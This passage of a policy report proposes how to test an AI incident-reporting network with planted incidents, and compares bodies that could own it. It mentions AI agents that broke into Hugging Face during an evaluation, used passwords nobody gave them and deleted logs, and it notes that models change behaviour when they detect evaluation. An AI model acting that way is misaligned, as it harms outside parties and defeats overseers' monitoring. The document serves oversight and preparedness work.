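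### Who should watch the tests

Evaluators of an exercise need different qualities from the people who might notice an incident. Officials know the procedures and can handle secrets, but they may be grading their own agency or one they have to work with. Independent experts can judge whether a transcript should have raised an alarm, though whoever hires them may limit what they see. Civil-society groups may know less about the systems, but they are well placed to check whether someone with no government contacts can find out where to send a report. Journalists can't easily promise confidentiality, so it makes more sense to give them the results than to have them observe the exercise.

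The main argument for outside observers is that people judge their own readiness poorly. The Air Force listed empty observation posts as manned until someone tested them. Outsiders also need to be free to decide what they cover. The review that OpenAI commissioned after the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, left out the company's earlier missed warnings.

There are good reasons to keep tests closed. A full account of which planted breaches a monitor missed would help an attacker and could end up in the training data of later models. Staff may also speak more frankly in private. The Air Force's western analysts concluded that the volunteers performed so badly at night and in winter that the whole corps should stand down except in summer daylight, and the region's commander called the corps useless in peacetime. This criticism came from inside the Air Force, but outsiders had been critical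 too. In 1951 a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for either drastic cuts or a wholehearted effort to make the corps effective.

Secrecy also harmed the corps. The Air Force sometimes refused, for security reasons, to brief volunteers on the wider exercise, and the study group warned that the volunteers already knew how ineffective the system was. Participants in an AI exercise should therefore hear promptly how their own part went. Outside evaluators could watch under a confidentiality agreement if they can choose which records to examine and publish their findings after the deadline for repairs. This would keep an unrepaired weakness secret for a few months without letting its owner hide it permanently.

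In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators. An embedded evaluator could have read OpenAI's alert of 27 June on the day it arrived. The responders thought they could explain the alert and might have persuaded the evaluator too, but at least someone with no stake in continuing the run would have heard their explanation. An embedded evaluator who looks for incidents also becomes part of the company's detection system, and so shouldn't score it. Someone else would have to plant the test cases and keep them secret from the evaluator and the staff.

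The value of these pledges depends on their terms. METR's inquiry into Anthropic's break-ins concerns known incidents, but to watch for new ones, an evaluator needs to be able to open any transcript without asking permission and tell someone outside the company what is in it.

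## How to design a test of an AI incident network

Before evaluators can score a test, its organisers must decide what the network should do and how quickly. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* gives a method for this. FEMA last revised it in early 2020, and Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a request for comments on the programme's paperwork, suggests it was still in use in June 2026. The design below takes its main steps from HSEEP and adds planted incidents, blank periods and statistics.

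### An objective for each link

The programme asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of an imaginary Central City must send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. An evaluator can judge success by timing the alert. It would be much harder to tell whether staff had failed to meet a vague objective such as "improve information sharing".

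The table gives an objective of this kind for each of the six links. The deadlines are proposals, and organisers should shorten them where harm could spread faster.

| Link | Objective | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A member of staff opens the alert or record within 4 hours | The planted act |
| Recognition | That person classes the event as reportable within 1 hour | Opening the record |
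| Sending | The company sends its report within 24 hours | Recognition |
| Receipt | A duty officer opens the report within 30 minutes, at any hour | Sending |
| Assessment | An analyst grades the event and lists who else is exposed within 4 hours | Receipt |
| Action | Someone with authority decides what to stop within 1 hour | Assessment |

A network that used all the time allowed would take 34.5 hours, about six days less than in the billing case. The organisers also need a limit on false alarms, for example that staff flag no more than one in 20 harmless events as serious. Without one, an office could get a perfect score by treating everything as an emergency.

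Each organisation then signs what the programme calls an extent-of-play agreement, which sets out how far it will take part. For an AI test, the agreement should name the few people who know about the planted incidents, the systems testers must not touch and the people who can stop the test. Somebody senior has to sign it, because putting false evidence into a company's records without permission could itself be a reportable breach.

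### Scenarios of graded severity

For severity, organisers can adapt a scale from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes five warning levels above a baseline of zero, based on seven warning signs that include deception, manipulation, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The institute's *Q&A* says the levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene before the risk grows.

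The levels describe the overall state of AI risk, so they need adapting before test designers can use them to grade a single event. Level 1, for example, covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an evaluation, but they harmed an outside company, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4. Test designers should therefore grade a scenario by its effects and by how many warning signs it combines, wherever the agent was running. The table grades variations on the billing case this way.

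| Level | The institute's description, shortened | Test scenario | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs | An agent fails at a task and tries again in permitted ways | Leave it among the records as a decoy |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | In a sealed test, an agent tries a password that nobody gave it | Plant it in a developer's records |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use | A customer's agent uses such a password on a supplier's server | Plant it, using a dummy server |
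| 3 | A consistent pattern, or two signs together | Agents do this at three companies, and one talks an employee into widening its access | Have the three companies send separate reports |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three signs together, concealment or measurable harm | An agent also deletes the log of what it did, and customers lose data | Functional exercise with role-players |
| 5 | Controls fail and harm spreads on a large scale | Copies run in several data centres and the usual shutdown does nothing | Tabletop exercise |

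At Level 3, the office has to realise that three reports describe the same problem, which no company could discover alone. Level 5 remains a discussion because there is no harmless way to stage it, but the discussion may still be useful to officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the institute's own two tabletop exercises revealed a gap in people's knowledge of what a loss of control could lead to.

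*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses another scale, with three degrees. The lowest, "deviation", covers anything below the economic damage that US agencies treat as a national-level event. Most of the 2026 incidents would probably count as deviations, so this scale can't distinguish a false police tip from a break-in at three companies. It would be more useful for deciding when a response should become national.

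Most of the planted incidents should be at Levels 1 and 2, where staff overlooked or misread real events in 2026. Most exercises so far have instead started with an incident too obvious to overlook.

### Planted incidents and blank periods

In an ordinary exercise, the controllers' list of events gives each event's time, supposed sender, intended recipient, message and expected response. Planted incidents need the same list, but the testers lock it away and put each event where a real one would appear. At a developer, they might insert a doctored transcript among thousands of real ones, or have an agent's login appear in the records of a dummy server.

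If every planted incident started in a developer's records, few would reach the government office, because failures at earlier links would stop them. Testers should start some incidents further along. For example, they could write to the office posing as a small company that has been attacked and doesn't know whose agent did it. They can also use what the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* calls a contingency inject, a prompt that controllers deliver when a player fails to take an expected step. If nobody at the developer opens the transcript within four hours, a controller can point it out so that the later links still get practice. The evaluators must still record a miss at the first link, because the developer needed the prompt.

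Testers should plant incidents at random times, for example by drawing an hour by lot for each one, so that some weeks contain three and others none. They should also set aside blank periods, perhaps six weeks out of 26, in which they plant nothing. Staff know that a test programme is running, but not which weeks are blank. Any report during a blank period is either a real incident or a false alarm, which makes false alarms easier to count. Blank periods also give staff a reason to take suspicious events seriously, since they can't assume that the testers are behind them.

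### Announced and no-notice rounds

The programme recommends starting with simple exercises and making them more complex over time. An AI network could sensibly start with a tabletop exercise to find missing plans, then run an announced functional exercise to see whether staff can follow the plans, and finally run no-notice tests to see whether they do so on an ordinary day.

Comparing announced and unannounced results can help organisers decide what to fix. If a duty officer opens 19 of 20 announced messages on time but only 11 of 20 unannounced ones, the officer evidently has the training and equipment to do the job, so the organisers should look at the rota. If the officer opens only 11 on time in both cases, they should first try more training or a better mailbox.

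Hospitals in England must hold a communication exercise every six months, a desktop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*). An AI office could use this as a rough timetable, but it should probably test its contacts more often, perhaps monthly, because AI companies change their models and staff quickly. It could continue planting incidents all year and hold one functional exercise a year to test the decision to act.

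### Who scores the test, and how

The evaluators work from written guides that list the tasks and deadlines. They reconstruct what happened and when before asking why. This order is useful when several organisations are involved, because each will have its own explanation, and it is easier for them to agree on facts such as when someone opened a message.

When staff are short, the programme lets one person act as both controller and evaluator. This is a bad idea for planted incidents, because the person who wrote the incident knows where the evidence is and may think anyone should have seen it. Two people who did not write the incident should score the time-stamped records separately, and a third should settle their disagreements.

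In this invented example, a national office and five developers run a six-month test with 20 planted incidents, four at each developer. The test stops after assessment, and the yearly functional exercise covers the sixth link. The second column gives each link's chance of success if the previous link worked.

| Link | Chance of success | Incidents expected to get this far, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
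| Noticing | 0.7 | 14.0 |
| Recognition | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Sending | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Receipt | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Assessment | 0.8 | 7.3 |

The whole chain succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). The figures also help to decide what to repair first. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.9 would lift the whole chain to 47 per cent, while ensuring that every report is sent would lift it only to 40 per cent. But better noticing may cost far more, so a cheap repair to the reporting form could still come first.

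These are the network's true probabilities. Real testers would see only a count, such as 7 successes out of 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result runs from about 15 to 59 per cent, so testers could not distinguish a very poor network from a mediocre one after a single round. The overall rate can also hide one developer's poor performance. If four developers caught everything and the fifth caught nothing, the overall rate would still be 80 per cent.

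### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose instead that a monitor catches all 20 planted incidents. If its true miss rate is *m*, and the incidents are independent of one another, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a monitor detects all 20 incidents in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 14 per cent, so it could still be missing one incident in seven. Getting the bound below 5 per cent takes 59 incidents with no misses. One miss in 20 raises the bound to about 22 per cent, and a tester who allows for one miss needs 93 incidents to get below 5 per cent.

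Organisers can easily send 59 test messages to a mailbox, but a developer that receives four planted incidents every six months would need more than seven years to reach 59. By then, its models and most of its staff would have changed. Organisers can pool results from several developers, but this hides differences between them. They can't plant the same transcript 59 times in one afternoon instead, because those trials would not be independent.

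### False alarms

The test must also score how the office handles harmless reports. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 reports are serious, and screening catches 90 per cent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 4.5 serious reports on average and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 8 per cent of flagged reports will be serious. For half of them to be serious, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

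Planting incidents raises this percentage. If testers add 20 planted incidents to the 1,000 reports and screening works as well as before, about 31 per cent of flagged reports will be either serious or planted. The office would seem nearly four times better at choosing what to flag, though only the mix of reports had changed. Evaluators should therefore publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and estimate the share of serious reports from the blank periods.

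### Keeping a test from being taken for a real event

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large incoming Soviet missile strike. Data from an exercise tape had entered the live warning system by mistake. Fighters took off and missile crews went on alert. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. The Air Force later built a separate facility so that staff no longer had to run such tests on the live system.

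The false alert in Hawaii is closer to a mistake an AI office might make, because it began with a no-notice drill. On 13 January 2018, a night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency decided to test the staff during a change of shift. The day supervisor misunderstood which shift the drill was for, so nobody supervised the day staff during it. According to the FCC's investigation, the night supervisor played a recorded message that said "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". One officer said he had heard only the second phrase. He sent a real missile warning to phones across the state, using software that did little to distinguish a test from a live alert and did not require a second person's approval. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to phones.

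The first precaution is to keep planted incidents away from anything that could cause harm. They should involve only dummy servers and invented victims, and nobody should be able to issue a public warning or cut off a customer in response to one. Developers also need to check their automatic defences, since software that shuts down an agent after a suspicious login acts without human approval.

Marking planted incidents as tests is harder. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* says that exercise documents and messages should be clearly identified, but a transcript labelled "exercise" can't test whether staff would notice the incident without the label. One solution is to give each planted incident a hidden reference number and list it in a register at a control desk that is open at all hours. Before taking any step that affects outsiders, staff must ring the desk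 on a number they already have and describe the event. Whoever answers tells them whether the event is planted, and if it is, that trial ends. If nobody answers, staff must treat the event as real. They must also ignore any incoming call that claims an event is only a test, since an attacker could make such a call.

Supervisors on every shift need to know that a no-notice test is possible and how to stop one, even if they don't know the date. The organisers should write a correction before the first incident, in case a planted event reaches the police or the press. The programme also calls for a plan to halt or cancel an exercise if a real emergency interferes with it. Afterwards, the office has to remove planted events from its incident figures so that they aren't mistaken for a real trend.

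A real incident may also be mistaken for a test. This could be the more dangerous mistake for an AI network, because OpenAI's responders had already dismissed a real alert as part of an evaluation. A programme of planted incidents gives busy staff another innocent explanation for a real alert. If they rang the control desk before dismissing an event as planted, they would know within minutes whether it was.

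### Repair and retest

Players discuss an exercise straight after it ends, while they still remember it. With planted incidents, they should do this as soon as each trial ends, and the results should identify people by role, not by name. The evaluators then draft the after-action report, and the organisations meet to agree on it. Under the programme, somebody should track every repair until it is complete and check that it worked.

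The programme's example of a repair shows how that last check can go wrong. After an exercise reveals confusion about who does what at a chemical spill, Central City plans a seminar to clarify the roles, with the details to be settled within 90 days. The city could easily confirm that the seminar took place, but would struggle to tell whether it had reduced the confusion. Each repair in an AI test should therefore come with a retest that shows whether it worked. For instance, if reports sent on Friday evening wait until Monday, the head of the office might have 30 days to set up a weekend rota. The fault would stay open until a duty officer had opened, on time, 20 test messages sent at random hours over several weekends.

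Retesting only the repaired link takes less effort and gives a clearer answer than retesting the whole network. Suppose the network in the invented example handled 7 of 20 incidents before the repairs and 12 of 20 afterwards. Even if the repairs had no effect, chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about one time in ten.

The response to the Manchester Arena bombing shows what can happen without this step. In May 2016 the police held an exercise called Winchester Accord that simulated a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The exercise overwhelmed the Force Duty Officer, the inspector in charge of the early response, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. A police inspector reviewing the force's readiness that year also warned an assistant chief constable of the risk.

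On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. Twenty-six minutes after the explosion, people were struggling to reach the police duty officer by phone, The Independent reports. The officer told the public inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chairman concluded that he "simply had too much to do". The inquiry found that the force had been well aware of this risk by 2017 and had not done enough about it, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. Greater Manchester Police have since admitted that they did not act on the lessons of earlier exercises.

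Winchester Accord succeeded as a test because it exposed a serious fault a year before the attack, but it failed to protect anyone because nobody with authority made sure the fault was repaired. ASIS International reports that the inquiry found some of the emergency agencies had no system for ensuring that their staff learned from exercises.

The repairs after the attack were more thorough. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* records that the control rooms had no shared radio channel that night. According to a timeline from GMFRS, the local fire service, the emergency services set one up that same month, and control rooms test it three times a day. In June they added a dedicated phone line to the duty officer, and in November they held a joint no-notice exercise.

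### Whether exercises improve real response

The same attack gave researchers a rare chance to study whether exercises help, because some of the people who responded had taken part in exercises two months earlier. Health services in Manchester held two in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop in which 108 people, mainly commanders, worked through a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a mock attack on the airport.

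Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in Britain. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. They said the exercises had made them familiar with the plans and confident in their roles, and that it helped to have practised recently.

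The paper goes too far in calling this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. It measured people's opinions of their own preparation and performance, and included only those who chose to reply. Those who had attended an exercise may also have been more experienced to begin with. The specific benefits are still believable because staff had just rehearsed a plan for exactly this kind of emergency, but few AI incidents are likely to match a rehearsal so closely.

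Wider reviews favour exercises but criticise the research on them. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies, of which ten evaluated a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The review describes research on the effect of exercises on real emergencies as underdeveloped. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, which covers 29 papers, concludes that exercises are undoubtedly an excellent tool but calls for more rigorous evaluation. That confidence is hard to justify from studies that mostly asked participants how they thought the exercise had gone.

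Participants don't always think exercises are good at finding faults either. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa whose participants rated them lowest on identifying key gaps. But countries that had trained together said that doing so improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic.

Exercises can therefore reasonably be expected to reveal some faults and to make people familiar with plans and with one another. There is much less evidence that they improve outcomes in a real emergency. Disasters are rare, so hospitals can seldom compare how trained and untrained staff respond to one. An AI network could make this comparison more easily if organisers randomly chose which developers held a tabletop exercise first, then compared how all of them handled the same planted incidents. With only five developers, the results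 would be weak, but they would be based on people's actions rather than their feelings.

### Objections to staged tests

Planted incidents may differ from real ones, because testers can only plant what somebody has already imagined and may leave clearer clues than a real agent would. Basing scenarios on published cases helps. For example, testers could rebuild the alert that OpenAI's staff explained away on 27 June, with the details changed. They can also check realism by asking experienced staff to tell ten real transcripts from ten planted ones. Somebody guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would suggest the planted ones are too obvious. No staged test can estimate how often a network would miss incidents that nobody has thought of.

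Organisers want staff to get better at handling incidents such as suspicious logins, but staff may also learn to recognise the tests, for example because planted transcripts always arrive on Tuesdays or always involve a supplier called Acme. Testers can check for this by keeping back some scenarios of a completely new kind. If staff improve on the familiar scenarios but not on the new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests. Automated monitors built on language models may have the same weakness, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Developers should therefore keep planted incidents out of their monitors' training data.

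A small office might reasonably complain about the extra work. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites earlier research in which shortages of staff and money were among the barriers to practical exercises. In the invented example, about nine planted incidents reach the office in six months. At three hours each, they would take up 27 hours of an analyst's time. Screening 1,000 reports would produce about 54 flags, which would take 163 hours at the same rate, nearly all of it spent on harmless reports. The office could therefore manage the planted incidents, and they may show it how to spend less time on harmless reports. Designing and scoring the test would take more hours, and a separate team should do that work. An office with only one analyst should begin with contact calls and postpone the rest.

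The objection about false confidence is the hardest to answer. A minister who hears that the network "passed" may stop worrying about it, and a developer may quote the result in its advertising. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the number of trials, the upper bound on the miss rate and the kinds of incident they planted. They should also give the result an expiry date, and withdraw it early if the developer changes its monitor or releases a much more capable model. Even then, people will forget the conditions attached to a pass. Failures are easier to interpret, since one missed incident proves that the network can miss that kind of event.

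## Which kind of body should own, fund and run the network

Someone has to receive the reports, pay the people who read them, and take responsibility for the faults that tests expose. In American aviation, one agency pays for a reporting system that another agency runs, and several proposals for AI use this arrangement as a model.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots but had no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. *Secret is safe*, an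 article from the pilots' association AOPA, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, said it didn't know what to do with United's information. The accounts differ on how far the report travelled, but in both the warning didn't reach TWA.

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August the FAA and NASA had drafted an agreement for NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and in April 1976 a contractor took on the daily work, according to the magazine Flying. The FAA funds the system, while NASA and its contractor run it. Ownership is less clear, because the FAA created the programme but NASA guarantees its confidentiality.

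Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they did or saw that they believe made flying less safe. Reports go to NASA, so the FAA doesn't handle the originals. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts, including people with experience as pilots and controllers, review every report within three days. NASA knows the reporter's name at first but later removes it, along with details that could identify anyone else involved, and published reports call the airport "ZZZ". Anyone can ask NASA to search the database of reports. NASA sends out an alert when a report reveals a wider hazard, and had issued about 4,000 by around 2002.

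Reporters receive confidentiality and limited immunity from FAA enforcement, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or accidents. The FAA gives up some chances to punish honest mistakes in exchange for hearing about mistakes that pilots might otherwise not have reported.

The FAA decided not to run the system because it expected people to distrust an office that could also punish them. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that having NASA receive and analyse the raw reports would keep everyone involved anonymous and bring in more information. NASA had no enforcement role and wanted the data for its research on human error. NASA gives much of the credit for the system's success to an advisory committee of aviation groups, whose members helped to design the system and then promoted it to their unions.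 NASA is praising its own programme, but the number of reports, which had reached 500,000 by 2001 and is now more than two million, suggests that people trust it.

ASRS was not built for emergencies. A three-day wait is acceptable for a report about a confusing chart, but an AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time. Pilots report emergencies such as an engine fire directly to air traffic control, and an AI incident network would need an equally fast channel alongside any system modelled on ASRS. The immunity would also be hard to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, and an AI office not backed by a regulator would have no such penalty to waive.

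### Learning and accountability

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies the systems by seven features: purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close to actual harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives.

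A reporting system's purpose largely determines the other choices. Some systems are meant to help prevent future incidents by learning from past ones, and others to hold someone accountable. Few are designed to do both. A company is unlikely to volunteer a report that could lead to a fine, and an investigator can't easily follow up an anonymous report. Wei and Heim conclude that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

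Different bodies also tend to serve the two purposes. Regulators generally run compulsory reporting and take complaints from the public, because they can act on what they learn. Agencies without enforcement powers usually run voluntary systems, and their inability to punish anyone helps them win trust. A regulator may also have a reason not to look for reports if many incidents would make its supervision look poor.

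Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting works. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. But companies read these laws narrowly. Where a law exempted encrypted data, they didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about breaches. If reporting control incidents became compulsory, a company might similarly claim that somebody had instructed the agent, which would put the event outside the definition of a control incident.

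The evidence for voluntary systems is more mixed. The American railway regulator copied ASRS and also had NASA run its version, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted operator is evidently not enough to make companies take part. Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would suit AI, because developers compete closely and are reluctant to share technical details, and because the industry has almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. But a handful of large developers should be easier to persuade than 800 railway companies.

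Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so their cases can't show how often similar designs fail elsewhere. They also excluded emergencies and attacks on AI systems. Their findings are therefore more useful for deciding how to encourage reports than for deciding who should stop an agent in an emergency.

One example in the longer version of Wei and Heim (2025) bears on speed. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency responsible, so the caller doesn't need to know which agency that is. A similar desk for AI could have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know whom to call. In American cybersecurity, by contrast, at least 45 reporting requirements are spread over 22 federal agencies.

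### What the AI proposals recommend

In *Message Incoming* (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed that Congress create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST. They chose NIST because it sets standards without enforcing them, works closely with companies, and already analyses software flaws for a national database. They also considered CISA, but doubted that it had the expertise to deal with harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI assistance with a chemical weapon. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let others see a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data.

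Robusto makes the same case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and cites the nearly 300 members of NIST's AI safety consortium as evidence of NIST's good relations with industry. Robusto helped write both documents, so they are not independent endorsements. Both call for legal protection for employees who report, which is sensible because a company may be able to guess who wrote a confidential report.

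A voluntary hub would work best for companies that already want to be open. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents. American states had also adopted a national list of reportable medical events in different ways, so nobody could combine their figures. Dixon and Frase recommend three channels under one set of minimum rules. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and the public and journalists would have their own channel.

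Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and recommends changes but doesn't regulate anyone. The events of 2026 may support this part of their plan more than any other. OpenAI decided which dates its outside reviewers could examine after the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas an agency with a legal right to the records could have chosen the dates itself. Dixon and Frase leave open whether a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body should receive the incident reports.

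*Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, which Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes making more use of existing regulators. If an AI-enabled product injured someone, the report would go to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which already tracks unsafe products and would record the part AI had played. NIST's AI Safety Institute, then newly created, would set common standards and combine the records from all sectors. This avoids creating a second office for every kind of product, but it works only for incidents that belong to a sector. It is hard to say which regulator should receive a report about a false murder tip or an attack on a platform for sharing AI models. Castro would also limit reporting to events that cause tangible harm, which leaves out near misses.

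Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, recommended that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents. The department might start with a pilot database covering the most urgent gap and later add reports from all UK regulators. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* says the pilot could build on organisations that Britain already has, including its data-protection regulator and its air accident investigators. The Centre would also like the reporting system to coordinate the response to major incidents where speed is critical, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*.

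A pilot is a cheap way to find out what people will report. The drawback is that one department would receive reports, manage the response and investigate the causes, jobs that American aviation divides between agencies. The UK AI Security Institute, whose test agents acted against real people in July 2026, belongs to the same department, so it would have reported that incident to its own ministry.

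### The objection to sweeping requirements

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects to broad reporting duties. He told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that they would burden developers, produce unnecessary information and possibly expose companies to lawsuits. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

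The point about unnecessary information is strong, since false alarms can easily take up most of a small office's time. The cost to companies is less clear. Filling in the form costs a company money only when something goes wrong, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting is comparatively cheap. But a company that must report incidents also has to pay for people and software to look for them all year.

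The Future Society, a nonprofit that supports a national database, replies that reporting reduces legal risk, because a company that learned from shared incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. This would help a company that acted on the warnings, but one that read about a fault and didn't fix it would have created evidence against itself. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the fear that reports will be used in court is evidently common. Lawmakers could reduce it by keeping the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone who sues.

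Thierer and the Future Society disagree less than they appear to. The Future Society would require reports only of high-consequence events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The police tip and the visa forms would fall under voluntary reporting, and the Hugging Face intrusion probably would too. A narrow legal duty to report therefore needs a trusted voluntary channel beside it, or the office will miss small incidents that could have warned it of a large one.

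### Six kinds of owner compared

The entries below are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections and on what such bodies normally do. A new law could change some entries, especially those on the power to compel.

| Owner | Power to compel reports | Reporters' trust | Round-the-clock staffing | Technical skill | Conflicts of interest | Ability to run exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
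| Standards body, such as NIST | None without a new law | High among companies, but few victims would think of it | Would have to create it | Strong on testing AI | Depends on cooperation from the companies it would assess | Can design and score tests, with less practice at live ones |
| Cyber agency, such as CISA | Limited, mainly over critical infrastructure | Good among security staff | Normal for this work | Strong on break-ins, weaker on other AI failures | Needs the same companies' help in its other work | Strong, including staged break-ins |
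| Emergency agency, such as FEMA | None without a new law | Probably good, since it has little stake in AI | Its main strength | Weak on AI | Few | Strong |
| Intelligence or defence body | Strong over its own contractors, weak over others | Low among civilians and foreign victims | Strong | Potentially strong, especially on hostile states | May use the same AI systems and want to keep their flaws secret | Strong, but the results may stay secret |
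| Independent board, such as the NTSB | Could demand evidence if the law allowed | High if it can't punish | Investigators on call, but not an emergency desk | Would need to recruit or borrow AI experts | Fewest | Better suited to scoring exercises than to running them |
| Industry body | Only over members, by contract | High among members, low among outsiders | Possible if members pay for it | Best access to developers' engineers | Severe, since members would judge themselves and their rivals | Good for members, but can't test a government office |

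Of these weaknesses, a lack of staff or skill is easier to fix with money than distrust or a conflict of interest, so the last two should count for more in choosing the owner. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. NIST could hire ten people and have two on duty at any hour, and an emergency agency could keep an AI specialist on call. It is harder to use money to persuade a volunteer programmer to trust an intelligence agency, or to make an industry body impartial about its largest member.

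The proposals above don't consider an intelligence or defence body as owner, though such agencies have secure communications, operate all night, and would probably be the best judges of whether a foreign state had stolen a model. But they would also know things they couldn't tell the companies involved. The US Air Force created a similar problem in the 1950s when it refused to brief its own volunteers. Military status alone needn't deter callers, since the Coast Guard is an armed service and runs a reporting centre for civilians.

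Different agencies could share the work, each doing what it does best. An emergency or cyber agency could answer the telephone, a standards body could assess the report, and an independent board could investigate afterwards. But every transfer between agencies adds a point where a report can be delayed. If each link works nine times out of ten, adding a seventh to the original six lowers the whole chain's success rate from 53 to 48 per cent. One body should therefore be legally answerable for the whole chain, even if others operate parts of it. No single body was answerable for American emergency alerts, and the agencies took decades to test them from end to end. California has made its emergency agency responsible for receiving reports, while the federal government made its own assignments in 2026.

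### Who should pay

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost Congress between $10 million and $25 million a year. They based the lower figure on the AI Safety Institute's initial funding and the upper one on the $73.9 million budget of a compulsory cyber-reporting programme, presumably scaled down. They did not base either figure on a count of the staff the hub would need. Assuming a duty officer costs $200,000 a year, the ten officers in the example above would cost $2 million, or 8 to 20 per cent of the estimated budget, so an overnight desk looks affordable.

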